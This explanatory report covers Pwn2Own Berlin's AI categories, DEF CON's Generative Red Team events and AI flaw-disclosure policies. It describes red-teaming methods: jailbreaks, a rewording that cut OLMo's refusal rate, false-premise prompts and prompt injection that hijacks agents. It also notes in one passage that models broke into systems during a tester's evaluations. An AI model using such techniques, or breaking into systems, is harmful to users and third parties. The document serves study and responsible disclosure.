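Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), written by an employee who helped with some of the AI entries, describes the contest held on 14–16 May 2026. The organisers publish a list of products, and contestants may spend weeks preparing an attack on one of them. The attack has to work on the current version, so an update just before the contest can ruin a contestant's work. With each entry, contestants submit a written explanation of the vulnerability and how the attack uses it. After a demonstration, the organisers question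 the contestants privately and check whether the vulnerability is new. The vendor then receives the details and can start on a fix.

The audience learns who broke into which product, but not how. The details stay confidential for a set disclosure period, which had not ended when Trend Micro's employee wrote about the 2026 contest.

When contestants find the same vulnerability, the organisers call it a collision. The order of attempts therefore matters, and a team that does good work can be unlucky because another team demonstrated the same flaw first. Collisions also support CERT/CC's objection to relying on secrecy, since they show that more than one team can find the same flaw.

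### What contestants broke in the AI categories

AI software first appeared at Pwn2Own Berlin in 2025. Trend Micro names two vulnerabilities from that year, one of them a critical memory error in Redis, a database that many applications use. The other was in Nvidia's Container Toolkit and let an attacker gain more control over a system than intended. The toolkit lets programs use Nvidia's chips from inside containers, which are meant to be sealed off from the rest of the computer. Trend Micro does not give dates for the fixes or the payments for either entry.

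In 2026 the organisers listed 13 AI targets, and contestants attempted ten of them.

| Product | What it does | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Writes and edits code as an agent | Five teams tried. One failed and one had a collision. |
| Anthropic Claude Code | The same | Four teams tried. Two had collisions. |
| Cursor | The same | Two teams tried, and both succeeded. |
| Ollama | Runs AI models on a user's own computer | One team found two bugs, one of them already known but not patched. |
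| LM Studio | The same, with a graphical interface | Two teams found bugs, and another withdrew. |
| LiteLLM | Connects applications to different models | At least one team tried. Trend Micro does not give the result. |
| Nvidia Container Toolkit | Gives containers access to Nvidia chips | Three attempts, two successful |
| Nvidia Megatron Bridge | Converts models between file formats | Four teams tried. The last had a collision. |
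| Chroma | Stores and searches data for AI applications | One team broke in remotely. |
| Oracle Autonomous AI Database | Stores and searches data | One attempt, which failed |

Contestants earned just under $1.3 million, but that total includes prizes for operating systems, browsers and other software. Those older categories had the largest prizes. Among the AI targets, Nvidia's products and the programs that run models paid best, though Trend Micro does not list individual prizes.

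Nobody attempted three of the targets, but this is weak evidence about their security. Contestants choose products they think they can break for a worthwhile prize. The organisers had also turned away some of a record number of entries across the contest, and then more contestants withdrew than expected. Trend Micro declined to speculate about the reasons.

All the contestants Trend Micro's employee questioned had used a language model at some stage, often to search for vulnerabilities or write the explanation. They said the models produced many false alarms but helped them work faster. If that continues, organisers will have more entries to check and vendors more reports to deal with.

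### Attacks on the software around a model

Most of these attacks would have worked much the same way on a product without AI. For example, an attacker who broke into Ollama could take over the computer running it, whatever model the owner had installed. Pwn2Own did not test whether a model would give dangerous instructions, invent a legal precedent or treat one group of people worse than another.

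The coding agents are a partial exception. Trend Micro traced their weaknesses to the powerful developer tools the agents could use and to misplaced trust between agents and users. An agent may ask a user to approve an action whose risk the user cannot judge. That is a problem with how the whole AI product behaves, even if a contestant exploits it to take over a computer.

Focusing on break-ins makes the contest much easier to judge, because a contestant either gains control of the target or does not. Judges of a contest for harmful chatbot answers would have to agree on what counts as a flaw and how many bad answers prove one, and a cash prize would make disputes over these questions more bitter.

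### What each design gains and gives up

The Forum and Pwn2Own both restrict who takes part and delay publication, while the Voting Village lets in any conference visitor.

| | Voting Village | Forum | Pwn2Own |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could take part** | Any visitor | 15 vetted researchers | Contestants whose entries the organisers accepted |
| **What they attacked** | Mostly equipment that organisers could buy second-hand | Equipment that vendors chose | Current versions of listed products |
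| **Time available** | 25 hours in 2017 | A day and a half | Often weeks of preparation |
| **What the public learned first** | Often the attack itself | That the event had taken place | Which products contestants had broken |

The Forum's researchers had newer equipment than most of what the Village could buy, and people who had built it were there to answer questions. The vendors could also fix problems before customers bought anything. In exchange, outsiders lost most of their ability to check the vendors' work. A visitor to the Village could see which machine had failed, but a county official reading about the Forum in late 2023 could not tell whether researchers had found a serious flaw in one company's scanner or a few small ones in every company's.

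Pwn2Own keeps more of the benefits of publicity. Customers know at once that somebody has broken into a product they use, and the vendor knows that the break-in is public, but attackers do not get the method. The prizes also attract skilled people who might not do weeks of unpaid work; the Forum paid only travel costs. But a researcher who finds a vulnerability in March has a financial reason to withhold it until the contest in May. Until then, the vendor does not know about it and customers remain exposed.

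Few beginners could take part in either event, so the events could not show, as the Village did, how little expertise some attacks require. A small group may also miss problems that a larger, more varied crowd would notice, which matters more when testers are looking for harmful behaviour than for a memory error.

The Forum also depended on the vendors' consent. Dominion and Clear Ballot could stay away, and the three companies that came could choose not to bring their older machines. The Village's organisers did not need that consent, and they could keep inviting people to attack a machine for as long as its flaws remained unfixed.

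## The Generative Red Team events at DEF CON, 2023 and 2024

The AI Village, a group of hackers and data scientists with its own area at DEF CON, has run two public hacking events for language models in Las Vegas. At the first Generative Red Team, in August 2023, more than 2,200 people tried to make eight models misbehave. At the second, a year later, 495 people tested a single model, and the larger prizes went to those who showed that its failures formed a pattern. The organisers changed almost everything between the two events, and their reasons apply to any public test of an AI product, though the models are long out of date and the results reveal little about how today's products behave.

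### How the developers came to take part

The Voting Village's organisers could buy a machine on eBay and let visitors take it apart. Most of the models in 2023 ran on their developers' own systems, and a user who kept asking for prohibited output risked losing access. The AI Village therefore needed the developers' consent.

AI Village's founder, Sven Cattell, describes the negotiations in the group's *Generative Red Team Recap*. A few developers were interested until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Many people then posted its failures online without telling OpenAI first. Cattell's contacts inside the companies understood that he was offering coordinated disclosure, but the companies' lawyers and communications staff saw AI Village as another group of critics. By the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel the event.

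Austin Carson, who runs the non-profit SeedAI, revived the plan. A trial with students in March went well, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy supported the plan. The developers then agreed to take part on two further conditions. The organisers would hide from participants which model they were using, and disclosure would come six months after DEF CON.

Cattell said in CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* that the agreements were "more constraining than I'd like". The developers did have something to gain. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, said that a company cannot "red team at scale" with its own staff and needs people with different backgrounds.

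Cattell had also taken advice from Beau Woods, who built a laboratory for testing medical devices at DEF CON. Testers there report each finding to the manufacturer immediately and publish after a repair. The 2023 agreement instead set a disclosure date that did not depend on a repair.

### Fifty minutes and 21 challenges

According to the organisers' figures in Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations over two and a half days with models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop to complete as many of 21 set challenges as possible.

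The format came from "capture the flag", a security contest in which players choose tasks and score points. One challenge was to get a model to answer a maths problem wrongly, and another was to make it describe a place that did not exist. An 11-year-old who got detailed directions to an imaginary volcano told CyberScoop that he had broken "probably seven AI". Other challenges involved political misinformation, hidden credit card numbers and prejudice.

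Participants submitted outputs they thought met a challenge, and judges awarded points. A sum or the existence of a volcano is easy to check, but some challenges were much harder to judge. One required participants to get a model to say that some group of people was less valuable than another. A participant got a model to say that doctors had more value than other professions, and the judges disagreed about whether this counted. Some thought the model was describing a job's value to society. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the design of the challenges, thought it was ranking people, since not everyone has an equal chance of becoming a doctor.

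The organisers had some warning of this problem. At a trial at Howard University that July, Cattell could not grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background. He concluded that one person could sort submissions but that final grading needed more than one person.

### What the success rates measure

The organisers published their results in 2024. The table gives the rates that ITPro Today reported from them.

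| What participants tried to get | Share of submissions that judges accepted |
|---|---|
| Wrong maths | 76% |
| False geography | 61% |
| A hidden card number, or administrator access to a fictitious company's network | More than half |
| False legal information | 45% |
| Overcorrection, such as praising a minority group but refusing to praise a majority | 40% |
| A claim that one group of people is less valuable than another | 24% |
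| Excuses for human rights violations | 20% |

These percentages are the share of submissions that judges accepted. Participants chose what to submit, and made 2,702 submissions from 17,469 conversations, or about one for every six or seven. Judges accepted 76% of the errors that participants reported in maths, but this doesn't show how often the chatbots got maths wrong overall. The 20% for human rights could mean that the models resisted well, or that the judges were stricter than the participants.

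The rates also don't describe any particular product. According to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints the report's summary, the data did not identify which developer's model produced each output. Some developers supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied a model with protective filters around it. A customer of any one of these systems can therefore learn very little about it from an average across all of them.

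The broad conclusion is more reliable. Participants found it hard to make chatbots break their rules and easy to make them state falsehoods. One well-known trick for overriding a chatbot's instructions failed in all 580 attempts, but asking a question that contained a mistake often produced a false answer. When a participant asked about the effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it is not, the chatbot described the country's large reserves of ore.

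The organisers noted that the most successful approaches were hard to tell apart from ordinary use, so a chatbot could confirm a user's mistaken belief without the user trying to trick it. Chowdhury argued that developers and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that reinforce users' misconceptions.

### What happened to the 2023 findings

Later that August, Mislove, an official in the White House science office, wrote that the organisers would give the companies the data so they could improve their models. There seems to be no public record of when each company received it. The organisers planned to give researchers a cleaned version of the data in September 2023, publish their report in February 2024 and release the full data in August 2024.

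The report's five authors included employees of Cohere and Google, two of the companies whose models were tested. The organisers let their partners, including the companies, review the report before publication, but maintained that their analysis was independent. The unflattering figures for maths and law somewhat support that claim. But because the data was anonymous, no company had to answer publicly for its own results.

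None of the eight developers seems to have publicly linked a change in a model to the event, though some may have used the data without saying so. Mislove wrote that the event had shown that outside red-teaming "can be an effective tool to identify novel AI risks", but the organisers were still analysing the results then. The AI Village's 2025 announcement, *Generative Red Team 3*, is much less favourable. It states that the 2023 format "did not lead to the discovery of unknown flaws" or show how to improve the models. The AI Village was promoting a new format at the time, but organisers rarely criticise their own event in this way without reason.

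### 2024: one model and a document to test it against

The AI Village wanted participants in the second event to do work that a developer could use. In its announcement, it argued that a vendor can dismiss any single bad output as statistically irrelevant, since no model is right every time. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2024) called the event "less flashy and more procedural" than the first.

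The target was OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and its filter, WildGuard. Staff from Ai2 and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, acted as the vendor. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* explains that they would decide, as a company would, whether each reported flaw was real. A participant who disagreed with a rejection could ask independent experts to mediate.

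Participants received a model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. Any behaviour that broke the card's claims counted as a flaw. Reviewers judged each report on three points:

- **Significance:** does the failure matter?
- **Evidence:** does the data support the claim?
- **Consistency:** does the behaviour conflict with the documentation?

McGregor and colleagues, who include members of the vendor panel, admit that the card's claims were "intentionally lofty and unachievable". The card presented OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model, which gave participants plenty to attack. A company with a reputation to protect would have good reason to write a vaguer card, and outsiders would then find it harder to prove that its product didn't meet the card's claims.

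Over two days, the 495 participants submitted 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 they had budgeted. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, a joint publication of DEF CON and the University of Chicago, reports a slightly higher total of $7,850, paid to 48 people, but on either figure most participants earned nothing.

### Why one bad answer was usually not enough

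Reviewers sent most reports back at the first stage. The most common reason was that a participant had demonstrated a known type of failure once, without showing that it was systematic.

The refusal rate in OLMo's model card shows why they insisted on this. According to the card, OLMo refused about 90% of malicious requests, so about one in ten would get through. Even if that figure was right, a tester who sent 20 different malicious requests had about an 88% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

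If the model answered six of the 20 prompts, the tester would have a better case, because a model that really refused 90% of such prompts would answer six or more only about 1% of the time. With 30 answers out of 100, the chance falls below one in a million. Reviewers came to require at least 20 different prompts and to recommend more than 100.

The organisers' software recorded every prompt and output to stop testers from submitting only failures. Reviewers who checked samples of this data still found several reports whose arguments did not match it.

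An overall rate can also hide differences between groups. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a CSET researcher who took part, gave the example of a model that refuses 95% of toxic questions overall but only 90% of those about left-handed people. He asked whether the vendor should have to change its model card. Statistics can show that the gap is real, but someone has to decide whether it is large enough to matter.

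### How $50 and $500 changed what people did

Most people at DEF CON were used to finding vulnerabilities in ordinary software, where one successful attack is usually enough. Many were frustrated when reviewers rejected reports of a single successful attack. So during the first day the organisers introduced two levels of payment, $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for evidence of a systematic one.

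The smaller payment kept people interested, but it also rewarded repetitive work. A participant with one reliable jailbreak could submit variations on it and claim $50 for each, so ten quick submissions paid as much as one careful study. The reviewers stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks at the end of the day, and after that participants had to show that a jailbreak worked across many prompts to be paid for it.

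McGregor and colleagues describe the effect on a participant they call "the security engineer", whose story and winnings match those of Dustin Farley. Farley, in *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, describes himself as fairly new to AI and used to reporting flaws in websites. His weekend went like this:

1. **Friday.** He overslept, missed the opening and began submitting jailbreaks. A reviewer asked him to quote the claim he was disputing and compare its failure rate with the one he had observed. Farley went to the reviewers' table to ask what a model card was. By closing time he had sent six reports and earned four $50 payments.
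2. **Friday night.** After hearing about the new rule, he ran 20 prompts 25 times each, which gave him 500 outputs, and submitted a report at 3 a.m.
3. **Saturday.** The reviewers asked for more data. Staff from the UK AI Safety Institute helped him learn to use its testing software, and after more revisions he won his first $500. He sent his last report ten minutes before midnight.
4. **Sunday.** He won a second $500. Another report failed because he ran out of time to count the results.

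With seven payments of $50, two of $500 and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work, he earned $2,350.

One of his $500 findings was that a simple change in how a request was written reduced the refusal rate from 90%, the figure on the model card, to between 66% and 72%. This roughly tripled the failure rate. Ai2 added the lower figures to the card. His other $500 finding was that the model answered at least half of his requests for code used in attacks on websites if he worded them a certain way.

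McGregor and colleagues believe that Farley would not have persisted without both the early $50 payments and the later, stricter rule. They cannot know that, but Farley's account is consistent with it. He said he had not wanted to learn the testing software until a reviewer pointed out that he could spend half a day either setting it up for a large payment or arguing over a small one.

### The policy researcher and the invented laws

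Shea-Blymyer, whom McGregor and colleagues call "the policy researcher", also started with a jailbreak. It got the model to give dangerous information, and the reviewers paid him for it after he added some statistics. On the second day, he did not understand why they now wanted "flaws" rather than "vulnerabilities", so he asked an organiser. He came away thinking that his real target was the model card.

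He looked for uses that the card seemed to allow but that could hurt somebody, and settled on legal advice. He knew that a lawyer had got into trouble by relying on ChatGPT for research. He first tried to make OLMo agree with common mistakes about the law. This often worked, but he had to read every answer closely to see whether it was wrong. He then asked about laws that did not exist, so any summary had to be invented.

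His first report on this had eight prompts, with figures for how often each one succeeded. The reviewers told him it was promising but needed 20, so he wrote 12 more. The finished report showed that OLMo would give legal advice, which could be wrong, and would describe imaginary legislation as real. It won the prize for the best single report.

Shea-Blymyer's winning report needed no jailbreak. By his account, it won because it showed that the model was unsuitable for a whole type of use, not merely that it sometimes misbehaved. Most of the other participants concentrated on the filter. A contest that paid only for getting around guardrails would probably have missed his finding.

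### Does a change to the documentation count as a fix?

Ai2 responded to Shea-Blymyer's report by adding a warning to the model card that the model might give professional advice by accident and was not meant to replace a qualified professional. After the change, OLMo would still describe an imaginary law if a user asked about one.

McGregor and colleagues argue that the warning "substantially reduces the likelihood" of harm among responsible users, but they give no measurement of this. The claim is plausible for a company that reads the model card while choosing a model, since it might pick another one or block legal questions in its own product. It is much less plausible for that company's customers, who see a chat window and may never learn which model is behind it. The two court cases that McGregor and colleagues hoped to keep from happening again involved lawyers using ChatGPT and Google's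 Bard, and lawyers are unlikely to consult a model card before asking a chatbot for precedents.

Ai2 had also ruled out legal advice in other documentation, which the participants did not see, so the event in effect moved an existing warning to a more visible place.

Treating the documentation as the standard creates a deeper problem. If a flaw is a gap between what a vendor promises and what its product does, the vendor can close the gap by promising less. OLMo's card originally gave a figure of 90% for refusals. Farley measured about 70% under certain conditions, and the card now gives the lower figure for those conditions. The card is more accurate, and anyone building on OLMo can plan for the weakness, but an attacker can still exploit it just as easily.

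A documentation change is therefore best understood as a warning. It may reduce harm, as a notice to reformat Zip disks might have done for counties using the M650, but it counts as a fix only to the extent that the right people read it and act on it. Vendors should report it separately from changes to the product, because a customer who hears that a flaw has been "addressed" will probably assume the product has changed.

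McGregor and colleagues also discuss two ways of writing such documents. A vendor can permit every use except those it has found to be unsafe, or it can list the uses it has tested and treat all others as unsupported. Most developers took the first approach, which leaves users unprotected until somebody like Shea-Blymyer finds the next unsafe use. The second gives clearer guidance but is hard to reconcile with selling a model as good for almost anything. The paper recommends some combination of the two.

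After running both events, Cattell wrote in the *Almanack* that public red-teaming of an AI model "is not possible", because the documents describing what models should do are fragmented and the tests behind them are inadequate. The 2024 event suggests that this claim is too strong, since participants did produce useful reports once they had a model card to work from. But the organisers had to prepare that card specially for the event, and they later found that the tests used to produce figures like those on the card could be faulty. A participant who measured a lower refusal rate than the card's might have found a weakness in the model or a mistake in the original test.

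Ai2 predicted that later versions of OLMo and WildGuard would benefit from the reports. It is hard to establish whether they did. *OLMo 2 0325 32B Instruct*, Ai2's documentation for a later model, warns that the model has had limited safety training and can produce problematic outputs. That frank warning does not show whether Ai2 repaired any particular flaw reported in 2024.

### The filter that was set up wrongly

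Most of the reports concerned WildGuard, and while reading them the reviewers discovered that the event's set-up left refusals to OLMo. Participants could not see this setting, so they had no way to identify it as a cause.

It also makes the results harder to interpret. Many reports reflected the setting directly or indirectly, but McGregor and colleagues do not estimate how many of the failures an automatic refusal would have prevented. Some participants may have won money for reporting a weakness in the event's own set-up. But 200 reports from outsiders exposed the mistake within two days, and companies that build products from several parts can easily make the same mistake. McGregor and colleagues conclude that vendors should document how well the complete system performs, not just the model.

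### The work of reviewing 200 reports

McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. The reviewers had to read the argument, check it against the data, decide whether the outputs were harmful and look for a conflict with the model card. CSET observed that they worked "nonstop throughout the weekend". To cope, they made quick checks first and fully reviewed only the reports that passed.

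The reviewers also spent much of their time teaching. The organisers had planned the event in three months, using software from several suppliers, and had given participants little guidance. Reviewers ended up running what McGregor and colleagues call a help desk, where volunteers helped participants improve rejected reports. Both Farley and Shea-Blymyer won their largest prizes after this kind of help. It added to the reviewers' work but probably also led to more good reports.

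The workload would grow quickly with a larger crowd. If the 2,244 participants of 2023 had submitted reports at the 2024 rate, reviewers would have had about 900 to read. Organisers of a permanent programme would also have to deal with people they could not speak to in person.

McGregor and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the burden:

- **A public list of successful reports.** Participants could see what reviewers wanted and avoid duplicates. Farley asked for an example report too.
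- **A way to label outputs.** Participants had no means of marking each output as safe or unsafe, so they had to describe their judgements in free text. The paper calls this the most valuable missing feature. Automatic scoring had confused people more than it helped.
- **A reputation system.** Bugcrowd, which handled the submissions, normally filters them by a person's past success.

The reputation system can exclude capable participants. According to the *Almanack*, the top earner in 2024 had never heard of model evaluations before the event. A filter based on past AI reports would have excluded him, and one based on ordinary software bugs might have excluded Shea-Blymyer, whose background was in testing neural networks and policy research.

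More reviewers would not solve every problem, because some reports need specialist knowledge. The panel could consult legal experts on reports about legal advice. For other reports, the panel had to work out whether a chemical formula described something dangerous or illegal. Some requests were harmful only if the person asking had bad intentions, and some outputs, such as certain pictures of religious figures, are taboo in some cultures but welcome in others.

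The organisers also required all reports to be in English after reviewers struggled to grade outputs in Japanese and Korean. This was understandable in the middle of a two-day event, but it excluded a type of flaw that participants had found in 2023, when a German speaker told CyberScoop that the models were more likely to state false information confidently in German than in English.

McGregor and colleagues suspect that they managed to judge all the reports partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds and tried similar things. Doctors, teachers or speakers of many languages would have found more varied problems and needed more varied reviewers. The paper advises a vendor that cannot judge reports about some use of its model to consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it.

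### What the organisers left open about disclosure

Before the 2024 event, the AI Village promised to publish every report, appeal, prompt and output immediately afterwards, rather than after a six-month wait as in 2023. This suited the event, which was partly meant to test how the reporting process would break down. The promise was also easier to make with OLMo, one of the most open language models, than it would have been with a commercial product.

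McGregor and colleagues write that it remains an open question what to disclose, when, and what a vendor must then do. They do not recommend the same policy for everyone. Security researchers and vendors took decades to develop customs for disclosing vulnerabilities, and no equivalent existed for AI flaws. The event borrowed from a proposal for coordinated flaw disclosure, which would extend those customs to failures that are not security vulnerabilities.

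The promise also applied equally to every kind of flaw. Publishing Shea-Blymyer's report immediately carried little risk, because knowing that a model invents laws helps users and is of almost no use to attackers. Publishing Farley's method of getting around the guardrails was riskier, because attackers could learn roughly what to try from the model card that warned users about it.

### The AI Village in 2025 and 2026

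The AI Village announced a third Generative Red Team for August 2025. Participants would earn bounties for finding errors and omissions in evaluations, the sets of test prompts and checking code that developers use to measure a model. According to the announcement, the earlier events had attracted many newcomers, but vendors could not easily use their findings in large numbers. Evaluations are more convenient for vendors, who can rerun the same test on each new version of a model.

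It is unclear whether the third Generative Red Team took place. A later notice said that it would run online "in about a month", and in June 2026 the AI Village's page about the series still carried that notice and gave no results. *DEF CON 33*, a report on the 2025 conference by HackerOne employee Bozdemir, describes AI Village talks on how to organise red-teaming but does not mention the event.

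The AI Village's programme for August 2026 did not include a Generative Red Team event, or any other event at which the public could test a vendor's product and submit reports to reviewers. Visitors could enter two competitions, one to build AI agents that attacked specially prepared targets and the other to build tools that helped models play Pokémon. Several talks covered weaknesses in commercial products, including ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, but the researchers had done that work elsewhere.

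Shea-Blymyer returned that year with a poster about how to write a good report. For *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed 17 professional red-teamers and found that reporting was still inconsistent. The interviewees agreed that a report should state what kind of attacker or misuse the testers had in mind, how they tested, what harm they produced and what would help reduce it. In 2024, Farley and Shea-Blymyer had each needed most of a weekend, and several rejections or requests for more data, to find out what their reviewers wanted.

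## Reporting AI flaws outside events

Participants in the 2024 OLMo test could ask reviewers in person what a good report looked like, but someone who notices a flaw in an AI product at home has to work out alone where to report it. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know how to report flaws to OpenAI or Anthropic, and that even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Many people post jailbreaks on social media instead.

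### What vendors accept

The vendor is the obvious first place to report an AI flaw. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies up to August 2025 in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. About 40% ran a bug bounty and another 16% accepted reports without paying for them, but 36% had no public channel. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how often those policies accepted or excluded some common types of flaw.

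| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user should not see | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by studying its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (text that tricks a product into following an attacker's instructions) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements, or "hallucinations" | 1 | 6 |

Vendors mostly accept flaws that resemble ordinary security problems. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving these vendors and found that most of the incidents concerned harmful or misleading content. Journalists, users and researchers contribute to the incident database, so it may overrepresent failures that make good stories. Even so, bounties often don't pay for the flaws that the public hears about most.

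OpenAI runs two bounty programs. Its security program rewarded reports of 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a program for safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities. It covers agents, which are AI products that act on a user's behalf, and pays for attacks in which someone else's text takes over a user's agent. The attack has to work at least half the time. An attack that works one time in ten would not qualify, though an attacker who got 1,000 agents to read the text could expect about 100 successes.

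OpenAI's two public bounties don't cover jailbreaks. The company sometimes runs private bounties for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and researchers have to apply to take part.

Anthropic's public bounty rules, dated May 2026, cover only its infrastructure and code. The company asks people to email it about jailbreaks and other safety problems, but the address in the bounty rules differs from the one in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) and *Voluntary commitments*. It has also paid for some jailbreaks separately. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a method that reliably got past an unreleased set of filters on many topics.

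Google accepts three of the four types of prompt attack it defines, and sends reports of prohibited content to other channels. Microsoft publishes a separate severity scale for AI vulnerabilities. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, noted that Microsoft's bounty excluded prompt injections unless they exposed another user's private information. Microsoft changed its AI terms more often than any other company Piao and colleagues followed, mainly to adjust rewards. Finders therefore need to check the current version before they start.

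### Why vendors exclude jailbreaks

Google told researchers that a jailbreak affects only "a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Meta excluded problems that nobody could reproduce consistently. Other companies wrote that the reported behaviour was expected or had no effect on security. When OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in 2023, it explained that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs", as quoted by TechTarget.

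Google's first argument is reasonable when a user gets a chatbot to swear, but much weaker when the user gets instructions for hurting other people. The private bounties suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic recognise this difference.

OpenAI's argument is a better reason not to pay for reports than not to respond to them. A bounty needs a rule for deciding when two reports describe the same flaw, as the $50 payments at the 2024 event showed. But a vendor that finds a report hard to price can still acknowledge it, say whether it confirmed the problem and tell the finder what it changed.

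### Replies and permission to publish

In its policy on security vulnerabilities, OpenAI (2025) says it aims to acknowledge a report within three business days. It asks the finder not to publish details while it works on a fix, and promises to keep the report confidential too. Once it has a fix or "sufficient mitigation", it will agree a publication date with the finder. The original bounty rules, as SiliconANGLE (2023) described them, set a target of 90 days for giving permission to publish. The 2025 policy has no equivalent figure.

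Anthropic also promises an acknowledgement within three business days. Its publication terms are stricter, and bar a finder from revealing even the existence of a vulnerability "to a third party or to the public" before receiving written confirmation. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing to avoid harm to customers and others. However, it sets no date after which a finder may publish without confirmation. Read literally, the rule would also stop a finder from taking an unanswered report to CERT/CC, though Anthropic allows people to report similar flaws to other companies.

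OpenAI requires reports of security incidents to be unconditional, and Anthropic's safe harbour applies only to unconditional reports. This clearly rules out demands for money, but it is less clear whether a disclosure deadline counts as a condition.

These promises cover security vulnerabilities, so it is unclear whether someone who emails a jailbreak can expect a reply within three days. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, describes a researcher who found seven jailbreaks with colleagues from CERT at Carnegie Mellon. Two worked on Anthropic's Claude. He reported them, and Anthropic marked them "resolved". Shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, he tried one again with the same prompts, and it still worked. He says Anthropic did not answer his reports about it.

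This is one person's secondhand account. Anthropic might have made the jailbreak succeed less often without stopping it completely, and a single new success would not rule that out. But a finder who reads "resolved" will assume the vendor has dealt with the problem, and so may decide it is safe to publish.

Flaws in the software around a model can also remain unfixed long after they are reported. The security company Alt Security found dozens of vulnerabilities in products built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported that fixes existed for the five vulnerabilities Alt Security had identified publicly, while many of those it had reported privately still had none. Alt Security may have waited for fixes before publishing, so this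 does not prove that publicity produced them.

### Legal risk and account bans

Testing a chatbot's guardrails usually means asking for things that the vendor's terms of service prohibit. The vendor can stop this by closing the tester's account, without suing anyone. If the model runs only on the vendor's computers, losing the account ends the research.

Anthropic's safe harbour does not mention bans. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow its policy in good faith, but decides "in our sole determination" who has done so. The promise has other limits:

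- **It covers a narrow type of research.** The 2025 policy that contains the same promise excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of models. Somebody who accepts Anthropic's invitation to email a jailbreak may therefore have no protection under it.
- **It does not call the research authorised.** ES&S's policy does, and so does the sample wording that CISA gives vendors. Authorisation matters because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, punishes access without it.
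- **It requires researchers to obey all applicable laws.** A researcher who is unsure whether a test is legal cannot use the promise to settle the question.

The anti-hacking law is probably a smaller risk for someone typing prompts into their own account than for someone who reaches a vendor's servers or another customer's data. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but left open whether breaking a company's written terms can by itself make access illegal. Anthropic tells researchers to stop once they have proved that a vulnerability exists and not to keep any data they find, which reduces the risk of a serious violation.

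Researchers who wanted to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI asked for a copyright exemption like the one that helped the Voting Village. The Library of Congress rejected the request in October 2024. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from vendors' control over their platforms, which an exemption could not change. The decision left researchers dependent on vendors' permission, though it did not make AI research illegal.

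Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and in 18% of the others. These figures do not measure how much protection the clauses give. HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's programme, records whether each client has adopted its standard safe harbour and, separately, one for AI research. Anthropic had adopted the standard one for an earlier programme, now closed. Both entries are blank for the current programme, which might mean only that nobody has filled them in.

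### Coordinators and incident databases

A finder can also go to an organisation that takes reports about any company's product. The main ones do different jobs:

| Organisation | What it does with a report |
|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities with the vendors concerned |
| CISA | Collects reports of security incidents, especially in government and essential services, and helps with the response |
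| 0DIN, run by Mozilla | Pays for AI flaws and passes them to vendors |
| MITRE ATLAS | Studies attacks on AI systems |
| AI Incident Database | Catalogues harmful events, mainly from news reports |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Publishes a catalogue of AI failures and weaknesses |

The two databases help people see patterns, but they do not get flaws fixed. Cattell and colleagues point out that such databases have no procedure for coordinating disclosure or for letting a vendor dispute an entry.

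Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, including most of these and the forms used by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Three let people report anonymously. Nine had some way of making a report public, and eight coordinated with other organisations. MITRE's form was the longest, with 53 fields, and OpenAI's security form was the shortest, with seven. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or planned to, although the people who sort reports said they needed to know this to decide what was urgent.

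Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models may have to fill in five forms. Anthropic tells finders to report a shared flaw to each company separately, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. Even a finder with good contacts cannot make companies act together. In late July 2026, Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken into systems during its tests. Irregular considered this a single issue. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the four companies told the public separately, with Google last.

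### FLARE-AI: one report for several recipients

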